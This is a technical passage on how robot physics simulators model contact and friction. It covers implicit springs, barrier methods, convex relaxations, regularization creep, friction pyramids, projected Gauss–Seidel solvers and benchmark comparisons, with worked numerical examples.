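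Another remedy is to compute the spring force from the overlap at the end of the step instead of the start. This is implicit Euler integration, and it stays stable over a wide range of stiffness, as *Cosserat-Rod Based Dynamic Modeling of Soft Slender Robot Interacting with Environment* (2023) notes. It also rules out the timed gain. Let V be the potential energy of the spring per unit mass, so that v⁺ = v − Δt V′(q⁺) and q⁺ = q + Δt v⁺. The kinetic energy then changes by

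½v⁺² − ½v² = −V′(q⁺)(q⁺ − q) − ½(v⁺ − v)².

The potential of a one-sided spring is convex, so V(q⁺) − V(q) is at most V′(q⁺)(q⁺ − q). Adding the change in kinetic energy shows that the total energy falls by at least ½(v⁺ − v)² in every step, no matter when the mass touches down.

In the bounce from the table, implicit Euler removes about 77% of the mass's energy even though the spring has no damper, and it still removes about 15% with steps ten times shorter. A controller cannot gain energy by timing such a contact, but an optimizer may exploit the loss, because a part that hardly bounces is easier to drop into place.

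Many current simulators contain some version of this numerical damping. The contact law in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robot tasks, is

f_N = K · max(0, δ − (Δt + αδ) c_N⁺),

where K is the stiffness and α the Hunt–Crossley constant. The law predicts the overlap at the end of the step as δ − Δt c_N⁺ but keeps the old δ in the damping term, which avoids a squared velocity and makes the equation easier to solve. Even with α = 0, the term containing Δt acts as a linear damper of strength KΔt. The maximum with zero prevents it from pulling.

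### Letting the error set the step

Simulation programs in mechanical engineering commonly set the time step automatically. An error-controlled integrator computes each step in two ways, estimates the error from the difference, and repeats the step with a smaller Δt if the estimate exceeds a tolerance set by the user. This method had been too slow for robotics because ordinary integrators need extremely short steps to handle stiff contact and friction.

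Kurtz and Castro designed CENIC to overcome this. It computes one full step and two half steps and compares the resulting positions. Each step is a convex optimization problem that treats the contact springs implicitly, so the solver is guaranteed to converge however long the step is. As the tolerance shrinks, the result converges to the exact motion of the spring model.

They tested it on a recording of a real robot that drops a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and then empties the bin onto a wire dish rack. With fixed steps, objects passed through one another or rattled until the step was reduced to 1 ms, and the simulation then ran at 21% of real-time speed. With error control at a tolerance of 10⁻³, the visible artifacts also disappeared, and the simulation ran at 342% of real-time speed. Error control is faster because it takes short steps only during difficult collisions.

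The guarantee covers numerical error but not the choice of model, so a body at rest still sinks by mg/k at any tolerance. CENIC also does not guarantee that thin objects stay apart, though Kurtz and Castro report that a tighter tolerance tends to prevent such failures. They recommend a tolerance slightly smaller than the smallest feature that matters in the scene.

CENIC's error tolerance applies only to positions, not to velocities or energy. Velocity errors spike at every impact and would force very short steps, and including them made the simulation more than ten times slower in contact-rich scenes. Kurtz and Castro measured the effect on energy by dropping a 0.1 kg ball from 1 m onto an undamped spring contact of 1,000 N/m for 11 bounces. The energy lost was proportional to the step size. With a second-order variant, the loss was proportional to the square of the step size, but the variant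 was 5 to 20 times slower on a pile of hard objects. They therefore prefer the first-order version and consider strict energy conservation rarely critical in robotics. Between contacts, CENIC reduces to symplectic Euler with a varying step size, so the long-term energy bound of fixed-step symplectic Euler does not apply.

### Barriers that forbid overlap

A barrier method reverses the sign of the geometric error, keeping bodies slightly apart instead of letting them overlap slightly. Li, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Potential Contact*, add to each nearby pair of surface elements a potential that depends on their distance φ,

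b(φ) = −(φ − φ̂)² ln(φ/φ̂) for 0 < φ < φ̂, and b(φ) = 0 for φ ≥ φ̂.

The user chooses the distance φ̂ at which the repulsion begins. The force grows without limit as the gap closes: at a hundredth of φ̂ it is about 90 times as strong as at half of φ̂. Each time step then becomes a minimization. If x̂ is where the bodies would move without elastic or contact forces and Ψ is their elastic energy, the new positions x minimize

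½(x − x̂)ᵀM(x − x̂) + Δt²Ψ(x) + κ Σ b(φ),

with κ a stiffness that the program adjusts as it goes.

The minimization moves in finite jumps, so even with an infinite barrier it could land on the far side of a thin wall, where the energy is lower. The program therefore checks the path of every jump for collisions and shortens the jump to end before the first one. Bodies that start apart stay apart through every intermediate stage of the computation, at any time step, speed or stiffness. Li and colleagues tested time steps as long as 2 seconds. *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* (2026) adds that, with a suitable elastic material, the method prevents the small elements of a soft body from turning inside out.

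Because b is convex, the energy argument for implicit springs also applies here, provided the steps are implicit Euler, the floor is flat and κ is constant. The timing of touchdown cannot add energy to the particle, but the particle still loses energy, as it did with implicit springs. Raising κ while surfaces are close also raises the stored energy, so the argument no longer holds.

*Intersection-free Rigid Body Dynamics* (Ferguson, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to rigid bodies as Rigid IPC. Points on a rotating body follow curved paths, so the collision check divides each path into short straight pieces with a safety margin around them. The paper compared Rigid IPC with four established simulators. Bullet needed steps as short as 0.1 ms to avoid overlap completely in some simple scenes, such as a stack of five cubes. In Chrono, a bolt turning in a nut soon cut into the thread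 and stuck at every step length they tried, but it worked when they made the whole scene ten times larger. In MuJoCo, they tried to remove the overlap between chain links by replacing implicit Euler with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator, by changing the contact solver, and by raising its iteration limit from 100 to 1,000, but none of these changes worked. The Runge–Kutta method is not structure-preserving, but its failure fits the source of the error, because MuJoCo's contact model permits small overlaps by design and a better integrator follows that model more closely. The tests were run on 2021 software by the developers of a competing method, though they published their scenes and settings.

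The barrier also has drawbacks. Contact forces act across a small gap, and if the user sets φ̂ large to make the problem easier, parts that only pass near each other repel. *Robust and Efficient Penetration-Free Elastodynamics without Barriers* (2025) mentions these spurious forces and names low computational efficiency as the method's main limitation. Li and colleagues reported speeds comparable to or better than those of other soft-body simulators, but Ferguson and colleagues found their own method orders of magnitude slower than rigid-body simulators, which is hard to accept in reinforcement learning. The simulation must also start without overlap, so a grasp from a dataset like DexGraspNet may need repair first.

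## Convex relaxations of the contact law: sliding objects that lift and held objects that slip

Springs and barriers replace the exact contact law with a force that depends on distance. Several robot simulators, including MuJoCo and Drake, instead keep the friction cone and drop one term of the law, so that each time step becomes a convex optimization problem. Without that term, sliding objects rise off the surface. MuJoCo and Drake also add a regularization term R, which makes the contact forces unique but lets held objects slowly slip out of a grip.

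### The exact law as one condition

Let K be the friction cone. Its dual cone K* contains the vectors that have a non-negative dot product with everything in K, and these are the vectors y with y_N ≥ μ‖y_T‖. With n for the unit normal, the Signorini condition and Coulomb friction fit into one statement per contact:

K ∋ λ ⊥ c⁺ + (φ/Δt + μ‖c_T⁺‖) n ∈ K*.

The impulse lies in the friction cone, the expression on the right lies in the dual cone, and their dot product is zero. The term μ‖c_T⁺‖ is the de Saxcé correction; Géry de Saxcé and Zhi-Qiang Feng developed this form of the law in the 1990s.

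To see that this is the exact law, apply y_N ≥ μ‖y_T‖ to the right-hand side. The correction cancels and leaves φ/Δt + c_N⁺ ≥ 0, so the bodies may not overlap. The zero dot product reads

λ_N(φ/Δt + c_N⁺) + (μλ_N‖c_T⁺‖ + λ_T · c_T⁺) = 0.

The first term cannot be negative because neither of its factors is, and the second cannot be negative because friction never exceeds μλ_N. Both must therefore be zero. Because the first is zero, contact pushes only where the bodies touch. Because the second is zero, friction at a sliding contact has its maximum magnitude, μλ_N, and directly opposes the slip.

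The correction is also what makes the problem hard, because it depends on the slip speed that the solver is trying to find. Without it, the condition describes the solution of a convex problem:

minimize ½λᵀGλ + (c_f + (φ/Δt) n)ᵀλ over all λ in K.

Mihai Anitescu proposed this relaxation in 2006. Beker and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the exact problem, but that standard methods solve the convex problem to any accuracy in polynomial time.

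### Lift-off and gliding

Without the correction, membership of the dual cone requires

c_N⁺ + φ/Δt ≥ μ‖c_T⁺‖,

and at a sliding contact that carries force the two sides are equal. If the surfaces are just touching, they must separate at the speed μ‖c_T⁺‖. Once the gap has reached

φ = Δt·μ‖c_T‖,

the equation allows c_N⁺ = 0, and the object glides at that height while the floor still supports it and rubs against it. At 1 m/s, with μ = 0.5 and a step of 2 ms, the gap is 1 mm. *Irrotational Contact Fields* gives a less favourable case, with μ = 1 and a step of 10 ms, in which the gap is 1 cm. A sticking contact has c_T⁺ = 0, so dropping the correction leaves its law unchanged.

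The glide is gentle if the slip speed builds up slowly, but a sudden slip can throw an object into the air. Suppose a sideways blow gives the 1 kg block a free velocity of 1 m/s along the floor while the gap is still zero. Under the exact law with μ = 0.5 and a 2 ms step, the floor supplies a normal impulse of 0.0196 N·s, and the block ends the step sliding at 0.990 m/s. Under the relaxed law, the block must end the step moving up at half its sliding speed. This requires a normal impulse of 0.416 N·s, about 21 times as large. The block ends the step moving forward at 0.792 m/s and up at 0.396 m/s, and then rises about 8 mm.

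A shorter step hardly changes this launch. If the sideways speed is u, the upward speed is close to μu/(1 + μ²) at any small Δt, so a block knocked sideways at 3 m/s rises about 7 cm. This calculation assumes rigid contact and no rotation, and a compliant contact would soften the launch. The launch probably explains why a cube bounced under the relaxed law when Le Lidec and colleagues started it on a plane with a sideways velocity. When they dragged a cube with a force that grew steadily from 0 to 20 N over one second, the difference from an accurate reference was proportional to the step length, as the formula for the gliding gap suggests.

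### Energy: no gain, but friction's work in the wrong place

The energy balance of a contact step was KE⁺ − KE_f = λᵀc⁺ − ½λᵀGλ. The relaxed condition makes λ perpendicular to c⁺ + (φ/Δt) n at each contact, so

λᵀc⁺ = −Σ λ_N φ/Δt.

This is never positive as long as the bodies do not overlap, so the relaxation by itself adds no kinetic energy. In a steady glide, φ/Δt equals μ‖c_T‖, and the expression equals the work that friction should remove. At zero gap, the expression is zero because friction removes μλ_N‖c_T⁺‖ and the normal impulse puts the same amount back into upward motion.

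The exact law leaves the struck block with 0.490 J of kinetic energy, while the relaxed law leaves it with 0.392 J, of which 0.078 J is in upward motion. When φ is zero, the convex problem minimizes the final kinetic energy, now with friction included. A larger normal impulse permits more friction, so the minimum occurs at a normal impulse far larger than preventing overlap requires.

Le Lidec and colleagues compared the energy of their sliding cube with the analytical solution. The energy computed with the relaxed law differed considerably from that solution, while the energy from a solver for the exact law followed it closely.

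### Damping and opposed contacts

Compliant versions of the relaxation glide higher. Drake's original convex solver, SAP, models the contact as a spring with a linear damper. Its design paper, *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* (2021), gives the spurious drift as

(Δt + τ_d) μ‖c_T‖,

where τ_d is a time that measures the damping. With τ_d = 10 ms, the block at 1 m/s with μ = 0.5 and a 2 ms step rises by 6 mm. Shortening the step removes at most 1 mm of this. *Irrotational Contact Fields*, a later paper on Drake's contact models, therefore calls both SAP and MuJoCo's regularized model inconsistent, since their gliding does not vanish as the step goes to zero.

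An object between two surfaces has no room to lift. For example, a sphere might slide without rolling between two fixed parallel plates, each pressing on it with 10 N. In the spring version of the relaxed law, sliding acts like an extra overlap of (Δt + τ_d)μ‖c_T‖ at each plate. The two extra normal forces cancel, but each adds friction. With a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, μ = 0.5, a 2 ms step and no damping, the total friction is 10 N plus 100 N for every metre per second of slip. A constant pull of 20 N therefore brings the sphere to a steady 0.1 m/s. Under the exact law, friction stays at 10 N and the sphere keeps accelerating.

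If the plates are rigid and leave a total clearance h, adding the relaxed conditions for the two contacts gives a speed limit,

‖c_T‖ ≤ h/(2μΔt).

A drawer with 0.1 mm of clearance in its rails could not slide faster than 5 cm/s at the same friction and step length, however hard a robot pulled it. The same limit applies to inserting a peg into a close-fitting hole. If the object already overlaps both walls, the rigid relaxed problem may have no solution, as Beker and colleagues mention for wedged bodies.

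### Why a held pen slips

Redundant contacts, like those of the four-legged table, leave G without an inverse. Regularization replaces G with G + R, where R is usually a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The solution is then unique and spreads the load over the redundant contacts.

Positive R also permits a faster method, in which the solver searches for the bodies' accelerations instead of the contact forces and has no constraints to enforce. For a robot hand with 16 joints and a free object, the unknowns are 22 acceleration components, whereas 20 contacts would have 60 force components. MuJoCo uses this method by default, and Drake's SAP is similar. Because the method divides by R, it cannot represent perfectly hard contact.

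In this formulation the force at a contact is

f = R⁻¹ Π_K(a_ref − a).

Here a is the relative acceleration of the two surfaces, Π_K returns the nearest point in the friction cone, and a_ref is a reference acceleration computed from the current state. In MuJoCo, a_ref has a spring term along the normal and a damping term −bc, so its tangential part is −bc_T.

When the contact is at rest, c_T and a are both zero, so a_ref − a has no tangential part. The nearest point in the cone has no tangential part either, so the contact carries no friction. A pen held between two fingers needs an upward friction force equal to its weight, but under this law it cannot get that force while at rest. Beker and colleagues use this example to show that regularization removes static friction.

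The pen therefore slips until the damping term supplies the missing force. At a steady speed a is still zero. If the fingers press hard enough to keep the force inside the cone, the tangential part of the equation is f_T = −(b/R_T)c_T, where R_T is the tangential entry of R. The slip speed is

‖c_T‖ = R_T‖f_T‖/b.

The normal force does not appear. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, MuJoCo sets R to a small fraction α of the diagonal of G. For a pen treated as a point mass between two immovable fingers, the tangential entry is α/m, and each finger carries half the weight. The mass then cancels as well, leaving

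‖c_T‖ = αg/(2b).

With the illustrative values α = 0.05 and b = 100 per second, the pen sinks at 2.5 mm/s, or 2.5 cm in ten seconds. A grip that can hold a tool for a minute in reality would fail in simulation. An optimizer could also exploit the creep, for example by letting an object sink slowly through the fingers to reposition it, which a real grip would not allow.

Reducing R_T or increasing b slows the pen but does not stop it. Reducing R_T also brings G + R closer to singular, which makes the problem harder to solve. With little regularization, the damping term multiplies the slip by about 1 − bΔt in each step, so b must stay below 2/Δt. The step length does not appear in the formula for the slip speed, so a shorter step helps only if the user also raises b.

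Legs have the same problem as fingers. Le Lidec and colleagues pushed a standing model of Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with a horizontal force. When the contacts had tangential compliance, the feet oscillated sideways instead of sticking.

### RaiSim's partial repair

RaiSim, a simulator used to train walking robots, prevents the lift-off by restoring the Signorini condition. It goes through the contacts one at a time, holding the impulses at the others fixed. If a contact would slide, RaiSim considers only impulses in the friction cone that leave the normal velocity at zero, and chooses the one that minimizes the same quadratic function as the relaxed law. The candidates form an ellipse, so RaiSim can find the best one by searching over a single angle.

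The repair costs RaiSim the maximum dissipation principle. Le Lidec and colleagues derive that the slip in RaiSim's solution has the direction of

−λ_T − (μ²λ_N/G_NN) G_NT,

where G_NN and G_NT are parts of the contact's own block of G. G_NT describes how much a sideways impulse changes the normal velocity. If it is zero, as for the point-like block, friction directly opposes the slip. At the corner of a cube it is generally not zero, because friction acts below the centre of mass and tips the cube. Some friction directions then press the corner harder against the floor and permit a larger impulse. The minimization favours such directions, even though they are not exactly opposite to the slip.

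In the sliding-cube test, RaiSim's law came closer to the analytical energy than the relaxed law did, but it dissipated too little. In the dragging test, the cube's contact points slid faster than under the exact law. RaiSim also relies on a guess about whether each contact separates, sticks or slides, and a wrong guess can prevent the solver from converging. Le Lidec and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of RaiSim because its source code is closed.

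### Drake's revised models

*Irrotational Contact Fields* shows why lift-off is hard to avoid in a convex model. A convex solver of this kind needs the contact impulse to be the gradient of a potential that depends on the contact velocity. Such a potential exists only if

∂λ_T/∂c_N = ∂λ_N/∂c_T.

In Coulomb friction, approaching faster increases the normal impulse and therefore the friction, so the left side is not zero. The right side then cannot be zero either, so the normal impulse must depend on how fast the surfaces slide. This dependence causes the lift-off.

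The paper's Lagged model makes both sides zero. It computes the friction limit from the normal impulse of the previous step:

λ_T = −μ λ_N,old · c_T/√(‖c_T‖² + ε²),

where ε is a small speed set by the user. Friction then no longer depends on the current normal velocity, and the normal impulse no longer depends on the slip. The gliding disappears, the problem remains convex, and the normal force can follow a realistic law such as Hunt–Crossley. A second model in the paper, called Similar, also accepts such laws but does not eliminate the gliding.

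Because of the delay, a landing foot gets no friction in the step when it first presses on the ground, and friction can exceed its proper limit for one step when the pressure suddenly drops. The delay does not let friction add energy, because the direction of friction still comes from the slip at the end of the step.

Held objects still creep, because the formula gives no friction at zero slip, but a harder grip now slows them. If holding the pen takes a fraction r of the available friction, the pen slips at a speed of εr/√(1 − r²). At r = 0.5 this is 0.58ε, and gripping twice as hard reduces it to 0.26ε.

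### Solvers that recover the exact law

A solver can also reach the exact law by solving a sequence of convex problems. It starts with a guess for the slip velocity, uses it to fix the correction μ‖c_T‖, solves the resulting convex problem, and updates the guess. When the guess matches the slip velocity in the solution, the correction has the right value and the impulses satisfy the exact law.

For the struck block, the first guess is the free velocity of 1 m/s. The convex problems solved in the first three rounds then give normal impulses of 0.0157, 0.0188 and 0.0195 N·s. The exact value is 0.0196 N·s, and each round here divides the remaining error by five. With many coupled contacts, the rounds are not guaranteed to converge.

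The sequence still needs a replacement for R where G has no inverse. A proximal method penalizes the distance between the new impulses and those of the previous round. Like R, this penalty makes each convex problem well behaved, but it vanishes once the impulses stop changing, so the final answer contains neither lift-off nor creep from regularization. The simulator Simple, based on 2024 work by Justin Carpentier and colleagues, avoids the waste of solving each convex problem completely. It runs one iteration of a standard method called ADMM, then updates the correction and the penalty. Kamino, published in 2026, uses the same scheme on graphics processors to run many simulations at once.

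Most of the computation in an ADMM iteration is a matrix factorization, which the solver can reuse until it changes the penalty weight. Le Lidec and colleagues timed ADMM on the relaxed law with two walking robots and a robot hand. Starting from zero, ADMM was slower than methods that treat one contact at a time but faster than Newton methods of the kind used in MuJoCo and Drake. Starting from the previous step's impulses reduced these differences considerably. The timings exclude the correction updates that the exact law needs.

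### Which engine uses which law

The table follows the classification by Beker and colleagues except for RaiSim, which their overview lists under the exact law even though their text describes its modified law. They caution that every simulator customizes its routine, so each entry is the nearest match.

| Engine | Contact law | Main departure from the exact law |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | relaxed cone law with R | lift-off, creep, compliance |
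| Drake (SAP) | relaxed cone law with R | lift-off, slight creep, compliance |
| Drake (Lagged) | convex law with delayed friction limit | friction one step late, slight creep |
| Chrono | relaxed cone law | lift-off |
| RaiSim | Signorini condition and friction cone | friction not directly opposed to slip |
| Bullet, ODE, DART, PhysX | separate limits on friction components, or a pyramid in place of the cone | friction depends on direction |
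| Siconos, Dojo, Simple, Kamino | exact law | none once the solver converges |

### Where the relaxation matters

The first argument for relaxed laws is reliability. With friction, the exact law can permit several motions from the same state, and in unusual cases such as wedged bodies it may have no solution. A regularized relaxation always has exactly one solution. Beker and colleagues therefore regard it as the default choice for reinforcement learning, where thousands of simulations run in parallel. A simulation with a small known error may still be useful for training, but one that crashes is not.

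Defenders also argue that the errors rarely affect the contacts that matter. *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* says that the main concern in robotics is sticking contacts, as in grasping, walking and rolling wheels, and that the convex approximation introduces no artifacts in them. But Beker and colleagues recommend exact contact laws for grasping and for moving objects within the hand.

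These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different approximations. Dropping the de Saxcé correction leaves a sticking grasp unchanged. The pen slips because of R, and how fast it slips depends on how the simulator chooses R. Le Lidec and colleagues criticize MuJoCo's choice as physically unjustified and find Drake's more physical. For a firm grasp held briefly, a small enough R may make the creep negligible. Deliberately letting an object slide through the fingers is a harder case, because lift-off then affects the motion the robot is trying to control.

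A planner may tolerate more error than a simulator. *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation* (Jin, 2024) simplifies the relaxed law further, to a formula that needs no solver. Controllers that planned with this formula succeeded in 96.5% of trials on several tasks in which robot fingers turn and move objects. They replanned from the observed state 50 to 100 times per second, so they could correct prediction errors before the errors accumulated. Jin presents the formula as a lightweight model for planning and control, not as a competitor to accurate simulators. The result is weak evidence that a relaxed law is reliable in long simulations without such correction.

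Le Lidec and colleagues made the most direct comparison for walking by running the same controller on Solo-12 under different contact laws. On flat ground with μ = 0.9, where the feet mostly stuck, the choice of law hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with μ = 0.3, the speeds under the relaxed law and RaiSim's law soon diverged from the speed under the exact law. The results under the exact law are an imperfect reference, because its contact-by-contact solver sometimes reached the iteration limit before converging.

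## Approximate friction cones and unfinished solves: grasps that hold too much

The convex relaxations keep the round friction cone and alter the normal law, whereas Bullet, ODE, DART and PhysX keep the Signorini condition and simplify the cone. To save time, many engines also stop their solver before it converges. Simplifying the cone or stopping the solver early can make a simulated gripper hold an object that a real one would drop, without any gain in energy that would reveal the error.

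### From a cone to a pyramid

Let λ_x and λ_y be the two components of the friction impulse λ_T. Coulomb's limit is then √(λ_x² + λ_y²) ≤ μλ_N. This square root and the slip direction c_T⁺/‖c_T⁺‖ make the contact law for one time step nonlinear. Replacing the friction cone with a flat-sided pyramid leaves a linear complementarity problem (LCP), which is to find a vector x such that 0 ≤ x ⊥ Ax + b ≥ 0 for known A and b. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) credits this step to Anitescu and Potra, who published it in 1997.

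The LCP has two advantages over the exact law. According to Beker and colleagues, it always has a solution, and Lemke's pivoting method finds one in a finite number of operations for any number of contacts. There may be more than one solution.

One common version gives friction K fixed directions d₁, …, d_K, evenly spaced around the normal, with an impulse β_k ≥ 0 along each. The friction law becomes

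0 ≤ β_k ⊥ s + d_k · c_T⁺ ≥ 0 for every k,
0 ≤ s ⊥ μλ_N − Σβ_k ≥ 0.

The extra unknown s acts as the slip speed, although *Realistic Haptic Rendering of Interacting Deformable Objects in Virtual Environments* (2008) notes that it is not strictly a physical quantity. If the contact slides, s is positive, so the β_k add up to the full limit μλ_N. Then only the direction most nearly opposite to the slip, or two neighbouring directions if they tie, can carry an impulse.

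This pyramid lies inside the true cone and touches it along its edges. With four directions it amounts to |λ_x| + |λ_y| ≤ μλ_N. The four-sided pyramid that Le Lidec and colleagues describe limits each component separately,

|λ_x| ≤ μλ_N and |λ_y| ≤ μλ_N,

and encloses the cone. At its corners both components reach their limits, and the total friction is √2 μλ_N.

### A pinch that depends on the wrist

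In the earlier pinch, two fingers squeeze the 1 kg block with 8 N each. With μ = 0.5, Coulomb friction can carry only 8 N of the block's 9.8 N weight.

With the enclosing pyramid, whether the block falls depends on the pyramid's orientation. If one of the pyramid's axes is vertical, the limit is the correct 8 N and the block falls. If the pyramids at both fingers are turned by 45°, a corner points straight up and each finger can supply 5.7 N. The total of 11.3 N is 41% more than Coulomb's law permits and is enough to hold the block. At an angle θ between these two orientations, the limit is 8/cos θ newtons, which exceeds the block's weight once θ passes 35°.

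The inscribed pyramid can instead underestimate friction. With a corner pointing up, it allows the correct 8 N, but after a 45° turn it allows only 5.7 N, or 71% of the real friction. At the same squeeze, it therefore never holds a pinch that would slip under Coulomb's law, but it lets some slip that would hold.

Coulomb friction is the same in every direction, so rolling the grasp about the line between the fingers should make no difference. In a simulator whose pyramid axes turn with the fingers, rolling the wrist by 45° makes the grip 41% stronger. A planner that minimizes squeezing force would find this quickly, because the force needed per finger, 9.8 cos θ newtons, falls smoothly from 9.8 N to 6.9 N as the wrist angle θ goes from 0° to 45°. A real gripper that squeezed with 6.9 N would drop the block. If the engine instead aligns the axes with the world, rolling the wrist gains nothing,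 but objects on the floor become easier to push in some directions than in others.

Dividing μ by √2 shrinks the enclosing pyramid until its corners just touch the true cone, so it never allows too much friction. However, the pyramid then allows only 71% of the real friction along its axes.

### Slides that bend

Under the maximum dissipation principle, the friction impulse at a sliding contact is the one in the pyramid that removes the most energy, which is generally at a corner. *Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (2021) notes that friction may therefore not exactly oppose the motion.

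Suppose the block slides across a floor at 1 m/s, at 30° to the x-axis, with μ = 0.5. Under Coulomb's law it travels 10.2 cm in a straight line. Under the enclosing pyramid, with its axes along x and y, the two velocity components each slow down independently at 4.9 m/s². The y-component reaches zero first, and the block ends up 8.1 cm away, at 18° to the x-axis. Under the inscribed pyramid, with its corners on the axes, friction acts only against the larger x-component until the two components are equal, then slows both together. The block ends up 13.5 cm away, at 41°.

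Le Lidec and colleagues saw this drift when a cube they set sliding along the x-axis of a plane picked up a sideways velocity. A test can easily miss the error, because a slide exactly along one of the pyramid's axes or diagonals stays straight. *FESD-J* (2023), a paper on optimal control with impacts, notes that the approximation is exact for two-dimensional motion, where friction has only two possible directions.

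The pyramid by itself cannot add kinetic energy. Zero friction is always permitted, so the most dissipative choice never has a positive λ_T · c_T⁺. But the pyramid does change how fast energy is lost. For a given slip and normal impulse, the enclosing pyramid removes up to 41% too much energy, and the inscribed one removes up to 29% too little.

A better integrator does not remove the directional bias of a polyhedral friction cone, because the cone's shape is an input to the integrator. *Linear-Time Contact and Friction Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates using Variational Integrators* (2021) pairs a variational integrator with a polyhedral cone, a combination that keeps this bias.

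MuJoCo's documentation describes LCP and convex models as different approximations to physical reality, each with strengths and weaknesses. But for grasping, the enclosing pyramid does more harm than dropping the de Saxcé correction, because the pyramid changes the friction limit that determines whether a grasp sticks.

### Projected Gauss–Seidel

Many engines do not use a pivoting method for the LCP. They use projected Gauss–Seidel (PGS), which is easy to program and can stop at any time. PGS visits the contacts one after another. At each contact it computes the velocity c that results from the latest impulses everywhere, and then updates

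λ_N ← max(0, λ_N − (c_N + φ/Δt)/G_NN),
λ_T ← λ_T − c_T/G_TT, with each component cut off at ±μλ_N,

where G_NN and G_TT are the diagonal entries of G for that contact. Each update corrects one contact and disturbs its neighbours, so the solver makes further sweeps until the changes die out or it runs out of time.

PGS can converge slowly even for a stack of two blocks. Suppose a block of mass M rests on one of mass m, with one contact between them and one at the floor. If PGS starts from zero impulses, each sweep multiplies the remaining error by M/(M + m). For equal masses, the error halves with each sweep and falls below 1% of its initial value after seven. For a 10 kg block on a 1 kg block, that takes 49 sweeps. If the engine stops after ten, the stack sinks into the floor at 39% of the speed that gravity added in that step.

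Beker and colleagues point out that when PGS stops early, the forces it returns are inaccurate but still lie within the friction cone. The stack violates the condition that forbids overlap.

Starting from the previous step's impulses speeds up convergence, as *Sparsity Exploitation of Accelerated Modulus-Based Gauss-Seidel Method for Interactive Rigid Body Simulations* (2019) notes. When the load is steady, the error then shrinks from step to step. A method by Kenny Erleben also improves the result for tall stacks by working through them from the bottom up and temporarily holding the lower bodies fixed.

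### Friction limits from an old squeeze

A starting guess from the previous step is less helpful when the load drops. Suppose two fingers hold a 0.1 kg block, which weighs 0.98 N, and each finger behaves like a 5 kg mass because it carries part of the arm. The fingers have been squeezing with 2 N each and now relax to 0.5 N each. The total friction limit should fall to 0.5 N, so the block should slip.

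PGS starts from the old 2 N, and each update removes only 2% of the excess because the block is much lighter than the fingers. After ten sweeps, about two thirds of the excess remains. The solver then computes the friction limit from a squeeze of about 1.5 N per finger, which is enough to hold the block. The excess also pushes the fingers apart, so this false hold lasts only a step or two here. Starting from zero would instead make the grip too weak at first.

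The order of updates within a sweep can add to the delay. Beker and colleagues describe a scheme that updates the normal impulse first, then limits friction by the new value. The staggered projections method instead solves for all the normal impulses with friction held fixed, then for all the friction impulses with the normal impulses held fixed, and repeats. Friction changes the normal impulses the contacts need, so a solver that stops after one round has limited friction using outdated values. Le Lidec and colleagues report that about five rounds are usually enough, although nothing guarantees convergence.

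### When the starting guess decides the outcome

Even a fully converged solver can give an answer that depends on where it started. If everything is perfectly rigid and the fingers lock in place exactly at the width of the 1 kg block, any squeeze S is consistent with the Signorini condition, because the two normal impulses cancel. The exact contact law therefore allows both S ≥ 9.8 N, where friction with μ = 0.5 holds the block, and S = 0, where the block falls.

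If PGS starts from zero, there is no approach velocity at either finger, so it never builds up a squeeze and the block drops. If it starts from the impulses of an earlier 20 N squeeze, there is nothing to correct and it holds the block indefinitely. In a real gripper, the elasticity of the fingers and the block would determine whether the grip holds, but a rigid model leaves elasticity out. A controller could learn to squeeze once, lock the fingers and rely on a grip force that comes only from the solver's stored impulses.

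The squeeze is an internal force that cancels over the whole body, like the friction forces that stretched the dragged cube in Le Lidec and colleagues' experiment. The cube weighed 1 kg and had sides of 0.2 m and a friction coefficient of 0.4. The stretching forces arise because PGS corrects each corner against the current errors of the others, and nothing in those corrections removes a set of forces that already cancels. With PGS the stretching forces vanished once the cube began to slide, since friction then had to oppose the slip at every corner, but under RaiSim's contact law they persisted.

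ADMM, the method that factorizes a matrix for all contacts at once, produced no such forces even while the cube was sticking. Staggered projections also seemed to avoid them. Le Lidec and colleagues report this as an observation, not a proven property. Regularization selects the smallest forces by design, but it makes held objects slip slowly.

### Solver benchmarks

Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the solvers in one C++ program, with shared routines for dynamics and collision detection, to separate the effects of the contact laws from those of the surrounding software. By default, they use a time step of 1 ms and stop a solver when its error reaches 10⁻⁶ or after 10,000 iterations. For the exact law, the error is the largest violation of any of its three conditions (cone, dual cone and zero product) at any contact.

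Their hardest test for PGS put a cube of 1,000 kg on a cube of one gram. All the methods that treat one contact at a time failed to converge, including PGS for the exact law, PGS for the relaxed law and RaiSim's solver. ADMM, staggered projections and a Newton method handled the test. The two-block formula explains the failures, since at a mass ratio of a million, 99% of the initial error would remain after 10,000 sweeps. Accuracy improved steadily as the masses became more equal, so less extreme ratios cause a milder form of the same problem.

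In a second set of tests, the four-legged robot Solo-12 (12 joints) and the humanoid Talos (32 joints) stood still while a force of 10 N or 80 N pushed them, and a ball dropped into the Allegro robot hand (16 joints). In contact problems taken from the two standing robots, PGS reached an error of about 10⁻⁵ reasonably fast but stalled before reaching high precision in the more complex cases. ADMM, Newton and staggered projections reached high precision in a few iterations, each requiring a lot of computation.

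PGS had the best running times on these robots when started from zero, but a short time may belong to a poor answer, because timing also stopped when a solver hit its iteration limit or stalled. Le Lidec and colleagues note that the timings measure computational effort, not accuracy. Their version of Drake's solver may also have been slower than the original because it used a simpler search for the step length.

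They also varied the time step for the dragged cube and compared each solver with its own result at a step of 0.01 ms. Longer steps changed the energy little under the exact law and RaiSim's law, but clearly more under the relaxed law, because the height at which the cube glides grows with the step.

### More sides or more sweeps

Extra sides reduce the pyramid's error in strength faster than its error in direction.

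| Sides | Least friction, inscribed | Most friction, enclosing | Largest error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 141% | 45° |
| 8 | 92% | 108% | 22.5° |
| 16 | 98% | 102% | 11° |
| 32 | 99.5% | 100.5% | 6° |

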